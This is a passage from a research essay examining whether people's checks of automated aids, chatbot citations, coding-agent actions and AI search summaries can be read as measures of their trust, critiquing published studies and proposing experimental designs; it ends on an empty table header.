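Some writers would not accept verification cost as a separate explanation. In the definition of automation bias quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Mosier and colleagues described the use of automated cues as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and people take shortcuts to save effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, makes this connection explicit: people naturally take the cognitive path of least resistance. On this view, B trusts the aid too much because he would rather act on an untested diagnosis than walk to the other building. Ferrario's definition, in which people trust a system more the fewer resources they spend on monitoring it, also supports this view.

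If overtrust means acting on untested output to save effort, B overtrusts by definition. But by his own estimates he made the right decision, and he expects more errors than A does. Fok and Weld argue that reliance is appropriate when a person could expect the AI to outperform them, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. The same reasoning applies to B's decision not to check. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the causes of an error and lead to the wrong remedy, because organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures. Training might persuade B to make the five-minute walk to the gauges, but moving them closer would remove the need for it.

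A more substantial claim is that wanting to save effort leads people to believe that the system is reliable. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 users of an AI tool for literature reviews how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Those who expected to save more time reported more of this trust (rank correlation 0.30). They may have trusted the summaries because they wanted to save time, or they may have expected to save time because they already trusted the summaries and planned to skip the checks. The question also combined trust with willingness to skip checks, so a busy user who expected errors could still have given a high rating.

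An experiment could test whether the prospect of a longer check changes people's trust in a system or only makes them check less. It would randomly assign people a one-minute or five-minute check on the same system and ask them to estimate its error rate before anyone checks. If the five-minute group gives lower estimates, the prospect of effort has affected their trust. If both groups give the same estimates but the five-minute group checks less, effort is reducing checking separately from trust.

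The maze studies are evidence against the idea that people always take the easiest course, since participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a better explanation or a larger bonus made checking more worthwhile. People may still check less than their own beliefs justify. At the chemical plant, an operator who believes there is a 10% chance of error and skips a one-minute check loses 3.8 minutes on average, and verification cost does not explain that choice.

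Verification cost can also lead to overtrust over time. Someone who skips checks that take a lot of time or effort finds fewer errors, so her estimate of *p* may fall even though the system has not improved. An observer who later found high trust and few checks could easily conclude that the trust came first.

### Separating cost from trust

The simplest way for researchers to rule out verification cost is to make checking take the same time and effort for everyone, for example by putting the evidence behind the same button with the same delay. The amount they choose matters, because nearly everyone will check if it is very small and nearly no one will if it is very large. At the chemical plant, a three-minute check would reveal the difference between A and B, but a one-minute or five-minute check would not. A pilot study could find an amount at which about half the participants check.

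Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to measure verification cost instead. They could time each person's checks and compare people whose checks take equally long. Timing only the checks that people choose to make would be misleading, because people probably skip the ones that look slow. A better method is to require checks on a random sample of outputs and use those times to estimate how long the rest would take. Researchers would also have to allow for skill, since an expert may find more errors in the same time.

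The last maze study measured the value of easier checking in money. Participants chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward for one that also had an explanation. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward over five choices to find the point at which each participant valued the two options equally. Participants were willing to give up 18.6 credits more (about 1.9 cents per maze) for an explanation shown as a line than for one in words. The AI was equally accurate with both, so this difference is roughly what the easier check was worth to them.

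Researchers can also charge people for the check itself, as Perret and colleagues suggested for verifying a chatbot's advice. A fixed charge shows only whether someone thinks the check is worth at least that much, whereas a bid shows how much they think it is worth. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure how much people would pay to use an AI tool on a task with a 50-cent reward. Each participant named the most they would pay, and the computer then drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid that price rather than their bid and got to use the tool. Participants therefore do best by bidding what the tool is worth to them, since a lower bid risks missing a price they would have accepted and a higher one risks paying more than the tool is worth.

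That experiment put a price on using an AI, but the same method would work for checking its answers. Suppose participants receive an AI's answer, earn 50 cents if their final answer is right, and can bid for a check that always reveals the correct answer (*d* = 1). The check is worth 50*p* cents to someone who would otherwise accept the AI's answer, so a bid of 2.5 cents implies a believed error rate of 5%, and a bid of 5 cents implies 10%. Operator B would bid twice as much as operator A, and the observer would correctly conclude that B trusts the aid less.

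Bids can still reflect more than trust. A cautious person may pay extra to avoid the risk of losing the reward, and a curious one may pay just to see the answer. Researchers could estimate these effects by telling participants the exact error rate in some trials. If a participant knows that the chance of error is 10%, and a check is therefore worth 5 cents on average, a bid of 8 cents includes 3 cents for something other than doubt.

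## Checking for reasons other than doubt

The time and effort of checking explain why someone who doubts a system may not check it. People also check systems they consider reliable, for example because they will have to answer for the result, are tired and doubt themselves, or want to learn something. Others check less because a colleague is checking too. All of these cases violate premise 2, because something other than expected errors affects checking.

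### Duty and accountability

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports two experiments on accountability, in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, describe results from two groups of participants, who may be the same people.

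These results compare people who felt accountable with people who did not, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. Performance differed only with how accountable the pilots themselves felt. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that reminding people they were responsible for the final decision also didn't help when they were choosing job candidates with an AI tool.

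*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable. The result concerns errors, so the accountable students may have checked the aid more often or just more carefully.

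Direct orders to check may achieve little. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students who had learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones. Those who had learned that they *must* verify them followed 3.31, but the difference was not significant. A third group, which also learned about the errors people typically make with automation, followed 2.59. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference. If the order to verify made students look at the gauges more often without catching more errors, counting their looks would have overstated their distrust of the aid.

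Another of Skitka's experiments casts doubt on premise 1, that people check more when they expect more errors. The aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the 40 students who used it estimated about 82% on average. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges on the same screen were always accurate. Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. These students may have expected the aid to fail fairly often and still have considered it the aid's job to watch the gauges.

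### Doubt about oneself

The Berlin psychologists who studied cross-checking with AutoCAMS also tested sleep-deprived people. Thirty-two engineering students worked with a diagnostic aid in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and the other between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults in both sessions.

The students checked the aid's diagnoses more at night, although tired people might be expected to save effort by accepting them. At night they opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 92% and 19.6 seconds during the day. Slower thinking could explain the extra time, but not the extra readings. At the end of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Among the students who encountered it, seven of 16 followed it during the day and one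 of 16 at night.

If the trust score is 1 minus the share of necessary readings opened, the students scored 0.08 during the day and 0.03 at night. An observer would conclude that a night without sleep had more than halved their trust in the aid, even though the aid's reliability had not changed. The researchers reported ratings of sleepiness and workload but not of trust, so nobody can tell whether trust changed.

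The researchers suggest that the students took more care because they knew tiredness made them prone to mistakes. Self-doubt does not always lead to more checking, since a person who doubts her own judgement might defer to the aid instead. The researchers also suggest that students may have checked more to keep themselves awake, which would involve no doubt. Asking students in each session to estimate the aid's error rate and their own would help separate these explanations.

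### A second checker

Suppose a colleague in the other building reads the gauges before each of operator B's repairs. Without the colleague, B's own check would save him 4.8 minutes on average, by the earlier calculation. If the colleague independently catches half of the wrong diagnoses, B's check saves only 2.4 minutes. B therefore has less reason to check, although he trusts the aid no more than before. The colleague likewise has less reason to check if B does, and if each relies on the other, neither may read the gauges.

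*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which participants who believed a crewmate was also monitoring an automated system cross-checked it less than those monitoring alone, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller among participants who believed they had a crewmate but expected feedback on their individual performance. In a similar experiment, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the task without expecting individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of two such people were no better than those of one person working alone.

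Psychologists call this social loafing, putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. The definition does not specify a motive. A person may check less because she trusts her colleague or because she thinks nobody will notice. The effect of feedback suggests that being noticed matters, but feedback would also give a trusting person a reason to check, because she would want her own result to be good.

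Other evidence suggests that people do respond to how reliable their colleague is. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) describes a study in which people checked a document after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable.

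In one of Cymek's experiments, participants searched images for a rare letter. First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds on each image. Second inspectors, who saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector, spent 7.0 seconds, and people working alone spent 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Trust in a machine cannot explain that difference, because no machine was helping the participants.

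The partner can also be a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects it found. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, which let the computer record how much of each board they had uncovered. The robot correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks but missed five of the 24 in the last block.

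The two groups did not differ detectably in how much of each board they uncovered or how long they searched. But students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot searched as usual but paid less attention, as some AutoCAMS students apparently had. The evidence is fairly weak, because the reported *p* of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The experiment also cannot separate loafing from trust in the robot, because the robot was both the partner and the system being checked.

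### Opening a source to learn from it

People also open sources because they want to read them. Someone who asks a chatbot how a heat pump works may open a cited article for its diagrams without doubting the answer. A trainee at the chemical plant may read the gauges to learn what a blocked valve looks like. A log would record both as checks. None of the experiments above isolates this motive, because their participants had little reason to open a reading other than the task.

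An experimenter could separate checking caused by doubt from other checking by having an expert verify a chatbot's answers and telling a randomly chosen half of the users that the answers have been verified. Suppose 30% of the users who aren't told open a source, and 20% of those who are told still open one. If users believe the assurance, doubt accounts for about a third of the checking in the first group, and curiosity, habit or a need for more detail accounts for the rest.

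People who click out of curiosity can still find errors. Someone who opens an article for its diagrams may notice that it contradicts the chatbot. The click then has the same effect as a deliberate check, even though doubt did not cause it.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

People may check less in one way because they have started to check in another. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead let it act without asking, and interrupt it when they want to step in.

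Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

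Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve actions one at a time and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, users who approve fewer actions are supervising differently, but not necessarily less.

The figures show fewer approvals, but they don't establish that users watch the agent as closely as before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. Someone who approves every action therefore makes about 40 approvals per session, while someone who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts about once in three sessions. The log of interruptions would be the same whether the user followed every step of the other turns or was away from the computer.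 Approvals are equally ambiguous, since a user can click through all 40 without reading any.

Users also interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Anthropic had its own model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

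Experienced users may also differ from new ones in ways other than experience. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that some of the change may come from people moving away from the default settings.

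Some oversight takes place before the agent starts work. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and five for novices, and experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in verified success. What users asked the agent to verify was one sign of their expertise. An expert who specifies which tests the code must pass has arranged a check that is not recorded as an approval or an interruption. However, Anthropic's model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them.

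To find out whether experienced users supervise less, researchers could give new and experienced users the same tasks and compare how many of the agent's mistakes each group catches. If experienced users caught as many with fewer approvals, they would have changed how they supervise without supervising less.

### Instructions, roles and goals

Before treating the chemical plant records as evidence of trust, the observer has to know what instructions the operators had, who else was checking and why each operator read the gauges. Suppose a plant rule required operator A to read the gauges before two of her five repairs, and she read them before a third to teach a trainee. That leaves only two repairs where she chose to check the diagnosis. Suppose also that a colleague of B's read the gauges before all five of B's repairs.

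In that case, the records don't allow a fair comparison of A's and B's trust, because B was never solely responsible for checking. A fair comparison would need repairs that each operator made alone, with no rule about the gauges and no trainee to teach. The repairs would also have to come from similar shifts, since the same operator may check more at five in the morning than at noon.

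## Source-checking and trust in chatbot experiments

Participants in online chatbot experiments have no plant rule to follow, no colleague who checks for them and no trainee to teach. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested in this setting whether people who trust an answer check it less. Following Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring", they predicted that citations would raise trust by making checks possible, but that people who checked the citations would trust the answer less.

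In a March 2024 experiment, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choice. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. About a third saw no citations, a third saw one and a third saw five. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and moving the mouse over a number showed its web address. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. The others saw addresses from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

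Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but that between one and five was not. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.77%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. Lower trust was associated with more checks, as Ding and colleagues had predicted.

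The paper also states that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, an increase that could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If they correlate at 0.3, the true standard errors are nearly twice the published ones. The effect of relevant citations would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random ones would not.

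### What a hover can show

Ding and colleagues counted a mouse hover over a citation as a "check". The address shown on hovering might reveal that a citation was irrelevant, but not whether the page supported the answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded hovers and clicks separately, and found rates of about 22% and 12% respectively for ChatGPT. If the ratio of clicks to hovers was the same among Ding and colleagues' participants, they opened a source for about 5% of the cited answers.

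Some hovers may also have been accidents, which are more likely with five citation numbers on the screen than with one. In the group with one citation, 25% of people hovered over it, compared with 58% who hovered over at least one of five. If each of the five had an independent 25% chance of being hovered over, the second figure would have been 76%, so accidents alone could explain the difference. The two groups' trust ratings were almost identical, yet anyone who took hovers as a sign of distrust would conclude that five citations made people much more suspicious.

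Differences between people also fit the theory poorly. Men checked more than other participants, and liberals more than conservatives, but neither group trusted the answers significantly less. Ding and colleagues had expected participants to check less over the ten questions, perhaps because trust would grow, but found no decline.

The main difficulty is that the direction of causation is unclear. The paper's abstract reports a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which suggests that checking lowers trust, whereas the theory holds that people check because they already have doubts. The regression treats trust as the predictor and checking as the outcome, but participants could hover over a citation before rating their trust, so the rating may already reflect what they found. The regression coefficient would be negative in either case.

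The random citations make this problem worse. Nearly half of the participants with citations saw irrelevant addresses, so hovering over a citation could give them a new reason for doubt. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not significant, and the margin of error is about 0.4 points either way. The result would make equal sense if finding an irrelevant source cancelled the citation's reassurance or if people had checked the answers they already doubted.

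People who checked a random citation did not trust the next answers any less. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, one wrong diagnosis lowered trust for most of a two-hour session. The chatbot users may not have noticed that the cited address was irrelevant, or they may have blamed the citation rather than the answer. Participants with random citations also made fewer checks than those with relevant ones, although the bracketed numbers looked the same in both groups until someone hovered over them. Perhaps some people found an irrelevant address and stopped checking because they thought further checks would not help, rather than because they trusted the answers more.

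### Why unused citations reassure

Hardly anyone checks citations, which seems odd if citations raise trust because people can check them. People may treat a citation as evidence in itself. A human author risks being caught if a cited source doesn't support the claim, so a reader can reasonably trust a footnote in a widely read book without looking it up. This reasoning doesn't apply well to chatbots, because an answer written for one user has no other readers who might have caught an error. In the experiment, everyone in a given group got citations with every answer, right or wrong, so the presence of citations didn't indicate whether an answer was accurate.

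Ding and colleagues attribute the effect to social proof, the tendency to follow what others appear to endorse. A citation suggests that some organisation supports the answer. People may also feel safer because they could check the source, even if they never do.

A citation makes an answer quicker to check, but it can also make checking seem less necessary. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour, and reading a source exposes 80% of errors. A user who thinks 10% of answers are wrong expects a check to save 4.8 minutes on average, before subtracting the time it takes. If she has to find a source herself, the check takes ten minutes, so she should skip it. A citation cuts the time to three minutes, so she should check. But if seeing the citation persuades her that only 5% of answers are wrong, she expects a check to save only 2.4 minutes and skips it. If the error rate is still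 10%, skipping the check loses her an average of 1.8 minutes per answer.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives stronger evidence that people do not need valid sources to feel reassured. In 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans Google AI search answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but only some saw it with clickable references. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. References raised the score by 0.09 points. For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. The replacement did not detectably change trust (−0.02 points), even on the first question, where people with references spent the most time.

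A bad link can lower trust only if someone opens it or notices where it leads. Li and Aral replaced one link per answer and left the others intact, whereas every random citation in the earlier experiment was irrelevant. Their null result therefore shows that people either rarely found the bad link or rarely cared about it, but it doesn't show which.

Li and Aral also report that each extra point of trust in AI answers went with 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds per question. The extra clicks are weak evidence against the idea that trusting people check less, because the researchers counted every click on the page, including those needed to fill in the ratings, and most of the groups in this analysis had no links to open. Trust also explained only about 0.1% of the variation in clicks.

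Participants who saw AI answers with references made 0.33 more clicks per question and spent six seconds longer than those who saw the answers without references. Some of the extra clicks were presumably on links. However, participants who had read an explanation of how AI search works, and also saw no references, made 0.44 fewer clicks than the same comparison group. Factors other than references can evidently change the number of page clicks by at least as much as references did.

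Trust dropped with the *PaperTrail* interface, which showed that evidence does not always reassure users. *PaperTrail* suggests that the interface may have raised trust among people who valued the extra evidence and lowered it among those who came across the AI's errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that an interface that only signals that an answer has a basis may falsely reassure users.

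### Source clicks and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people opened sources and whether this helped them. The 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. Half came with an explanation and half with three clickable sources, in every combination, so some answers had both and some had neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

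Sources improved people's decisions. When answers came without explanations, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. But sources also made people more confident in their final answers when the chatbot was wrong (5.43 out of 7, up from 4.92), and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

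Participants opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any, but 189 people never opened a source and 45 opened one every time. If everyone had opened sources at the average rate, independently each time, about 93 people would never have opened one and only one or two would have done so every time. People were therefore fairly consistent in whether they opened sources, at least during the experiment. The differences between people might reflect general distrust of AI, but also diligence, curiosity or a wish to finish quickly.

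Kim and colleagues did not ask participants about their trust in Theta. The closest measure is participants' ratings of how well each response justified its answer. Participants gave lower ratings when they had opened a source.

| Theta's answer | Source | Participants who answered correctly | Rating of justification (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Not opened | 74.8% | 5.29 |
| Right | Opened | 81.7% | 5.04 |
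| Wrong | Not opened | 24.2% | 4.87 |
| Wrong | Opened | 37.0% | 4.08 |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have opened sources because they found the justification poor, or found it poor because of what they read. The table shows that participants opened sources about as often for right answers (27%) as for wrong ones (25%), so wrong answers do not seem to have aroused more suspicion beforehand. If earlier doubt were the whole explanation, opening a source should go with the same drop in rating for right and wrong answers. Instead, the drop was 0.25 points for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. The extra half point probably comes from reading sources that contradicted Theta.

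The smaller drop for right answers is better evidence that people had doubts before they opened a source, because an accurate source should have improved their opinion of a right answer if it changed it at all. Doubt may therefore have led people to open sources, and opening sources may also have changed their opinion of the answers. This reading is tentative because Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between the two drops, and the people who opened sources were not randomly selected.

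Opening a source also did not mean that participants had checked the answer thoroughly. When Theta was wrong, 63% of the participants who had opened a source still gave Theta's answer. They may have skimmed the page, opened the least useful of the three sources or missed the relevant sentence. In a click log, they would count as having checked, just like the 37% who got the answer right.

People can also doubt an answer without opening a source. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that work out at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. They also rated the justification lower when it was contradictory, but did not open sources significantly more or less often. Readers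 can find such an error by comparing two numbers in the text, but the log did not record this check because it involves no click.

People clicked on sources more often in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They opened sources in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT provided them (64%), compared with 26% in the online experiment. The tasks and interfaces differed, but people may well be more thorough when a researcher is watching.

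### When the chatbot expresses uncertainty

To test whether doubt leads people to check sources, researchers can create the doubt themselves. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some answers with "I'm not sure". Participants clicked a "View Source" button for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. Because the researchers controlled which answers contained the phrase, reverse causation cannot explain the difference.

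Only six people took part, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. The published averages imply that people who left the source closed accepted about 60% of answers with a relevant citation and around 90% or more of those with an irrelevant one, although they could not tell the two apart. The phrase "I'm not sure" may also work as a hint, since someone who reads it beside a button marked "View Source" may guess that the experimenter wants them to press it.

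A much larger experiment found that expressed uncertainty can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw an uncertainty score for each answer, an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words shaded red.

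People who saw uncertainty scores for each step made fewer outside checks than those who saw none, so they trusted the AI more if trust is scored as 1 minus the verification rate. But they didn't agree with its answers more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that these participants relied on the uncertainty scores instead of independent sources. People who saw the shaded words did agree with the AI more.

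The scores could thus reduce checking without making people more confident in the answer. A participant who sees that one step is 40% uncertain may feel that the checking has been done for her, as operator B might if a colleague read the gauges. People also had to explore an interactive diagram to see the scores for each step, which may have used up time. Either way, something other than expected errors changed how much people checked, contrary to premise 2.

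The results also depend on which checks are possible. *Verification Without Distrust* points out that ordinary chatbot users can rephrase a question, generate a new answer or ask for an explanation. The experiments with prepared answers ruled these checks out. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a browser extension to follow people to other websites and AI tools, which captures more of what they do. But most people left the study when they learned they had to install it, and those who stayed may have been unusually trusting. The extension recorded which sites people visited but not what they read there. The paper acknowledges that it cannot pinpoint why some people rely on chatbots more than others.

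### A design that could settle the direction

To find out whether doubt causes checking, checking causes doubt, or both, an experimenter needs to measure trust before participants can check and to vary both doubt and checking at random. Participants could read an answer with its links disabled and estimate the chance that it is right. The experimenter would then enable the links and ask for a second estimate once participants had opened a source or decided not to.

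To vary doubt, the experimenter could give one group answers that are 95% accurate and another group answers that are 70% accurate, and tell each group the true figure. Some answers would appear in both sets, and the comparison would use only these. Any difference in how often the groups clicked on the sources for these answers would then come from what people expected. To vary checks, the experimenter could require people to open the source for some randomly chosen answers and leave the links inactive for others. Only half of the required sources would support the answer.

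| Measurement | If only doubt leads to checks | If only checks lead to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate for answers that people later choose to check | Lower than for other answers | Same as for other answers |
| Clicks in the group told "70% accurate" | More than in the other group | Same as in the other group |
| Estimate after a required check of an unsupportive source | Unchanged | Lower |

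If both processes occur, the estimates would show how much each contributes. Suppose participants first rate the answers they choose to check at 79% likely to be right and the others at 82%, and their final ratings are 74% and 82%. Of the final 8-point gap, 3 points were there before the check and 5 arose afterwards.

Asking participants for a first estimate may make them suspicious, so a randomly chosen half should not be asked. If that half opens sources less often than the rest, the question has affected behaviour. The experimenter should also ask what each opened source said, to separate people who read it from those who only clicked. The study would have to be large because checks are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in checking from 10% to 15% of answers would require nearly 700 answers per group, and more in practice because the same person's decisions resemble one another.

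The timing of the trust rating matters even if doubt causes every check. Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right, opens the source, finds that it agrees and raises her estimate to 95%. She leaves another answer unchecked because she already puts its chance at 85%. A researcher who asks only at the end will find that she trusts the checked answer more, although she checked it because she trusted it less. With an accurate chatbot and good sources, most checks would raise trust, so the link between checks and final trust could be positive. Many of the citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment were irrelevant, which would make the link more negative.

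## Source-clicking in everyday AI search

People who search the web at home have no researcher watching them, and many now get an AI-written answer without asking for one. Google puts an AI Overview, a summary with links to the pages it draws on, above the ordinary results of some searches. Researchers have estimated how often people open these links by tracking their browsing and by asking them.

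### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

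The 1% is a share of all visits to pages with a summary, whether or not the person read it. The app recorded only the addresses people visited, so the researchers inferred a click when the next address matched any of the first three links in the summary. This method misses clicks on later sources, but it counts all clicks on links that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as summary clicks. The researchers had to repeat the searches in April to find out what the pages contained, so some people may have seen a different summary or none.

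The sample seems large enough to show that the click rate is low, although Search Engine Journal considered it too small. A rate of 1% of 12,593 searches is about 126 clicks, which would give a margin of error of roughly 0.2 percentage points if the searches were independent. They are not, because the same people made many of them, but even a margin three times as wide would leave the rate below 2%.

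Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to record the clicks of 1,065 US desktop Chrome users for two weeks each in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension also removed the overviews and moved the other results up. In searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.61 in the group without overviews. These figures cover links anywhere on the page, so they don't show how many people opened a cited source.

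Agarwal and Sen also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information. Among people who saw the overviews, those who rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the rest, which is a quarter of the average. Among people who did not see the overviews, the difference was only 0.02. Trusting people may have let the overview replace a visit to a website. However, the difference between 0.10 and 0.02 could be due to chance, and comfort with AI tools was more closely related to clicking than trust was. People also usually open an ordinary result to find something out rather than to check the summary above it.

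### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told MediaPost that Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set" and did not represent search traffic. The mix of searches does matter. Overviews appeared in 18% of searches in Pew's data but in 42% of Agarwal and Sen's, and people may click more on some topics than on others. Google could settle the question by publishing the share of overviews in which someone opens a cited source. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data* describes two years of claims about clicks that Google did not support with figures.

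Google also said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that it gave no data for this either. Total clicks can stay stable while the click rate falls if people search more, since 1,000 searches at a 15% rate and 1,500 at 10% both produce 150 clicks. Google's claim also covers all clicks, and clicks on cited sources were a tiny part of them. By Pew's figures, 1,000 searches would lead to about 139 clicks, fewer than two of them on a source in a summary.

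A website owner may get a very different impression of how often people click sources. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports on a site that opted out of Google's AI features to estimate how many visitors they had been sending. The 21% is a share of that site's clicks, so it could be accurate even if 99% of the people who saw a summary citing the site never opened it.

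Google also argues that many of the lost clicks were "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly returns to the search. A revised version of Agarwal and Sen's paper tested this. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that clicks made with and without summaries did not differ measurably in bounce rate, time on the site or returns to the search. A quick return would also be an ambiguous measure of checking, because a website would record a bounce even when someone had checked efficiently by opening a source, finding the sentence that confirms the answer and going back after five seconds.

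### What people say they click

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) gives much higher figures. In June and July 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Of the respondents, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Within that group, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

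The report describes these answers as broadly in line with browsing data and refers to Pew's analysis. That is hard to accept for cited sources. If people who say "always" or "often" open a source for half of the answers they see, people who say "sometimes" do so for a tenth, and the rest never do, the overall rate would be about 20%. Even if the first two rates were only one in ten and one in fifty, the overall rate would be 4%, four times Pew's figure.

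Respondents may have exaggerated how often they click, or remembered the few searches where they looked further. Some may have counted clicks on the ordinary results under the summary, which would make the comparable Pew figure 9% rather than 1%. Frequent searchers also count for more in Pew's rate, whereas everyone counts equally in a survey. A proper comparison would require asking people how often they click and then tracking the same people.

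Newer surveys base their percentages on different groups. In a later Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, according to The Decoder, 4% of all respondents, including those who don't use chatbots, said they always or often clicked from AI chatbots to original sources. If one respondent in eight used chatbots, that would be about a third of users. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports on a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

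| Source | Type of evidence | Denominator | What counts as clicking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
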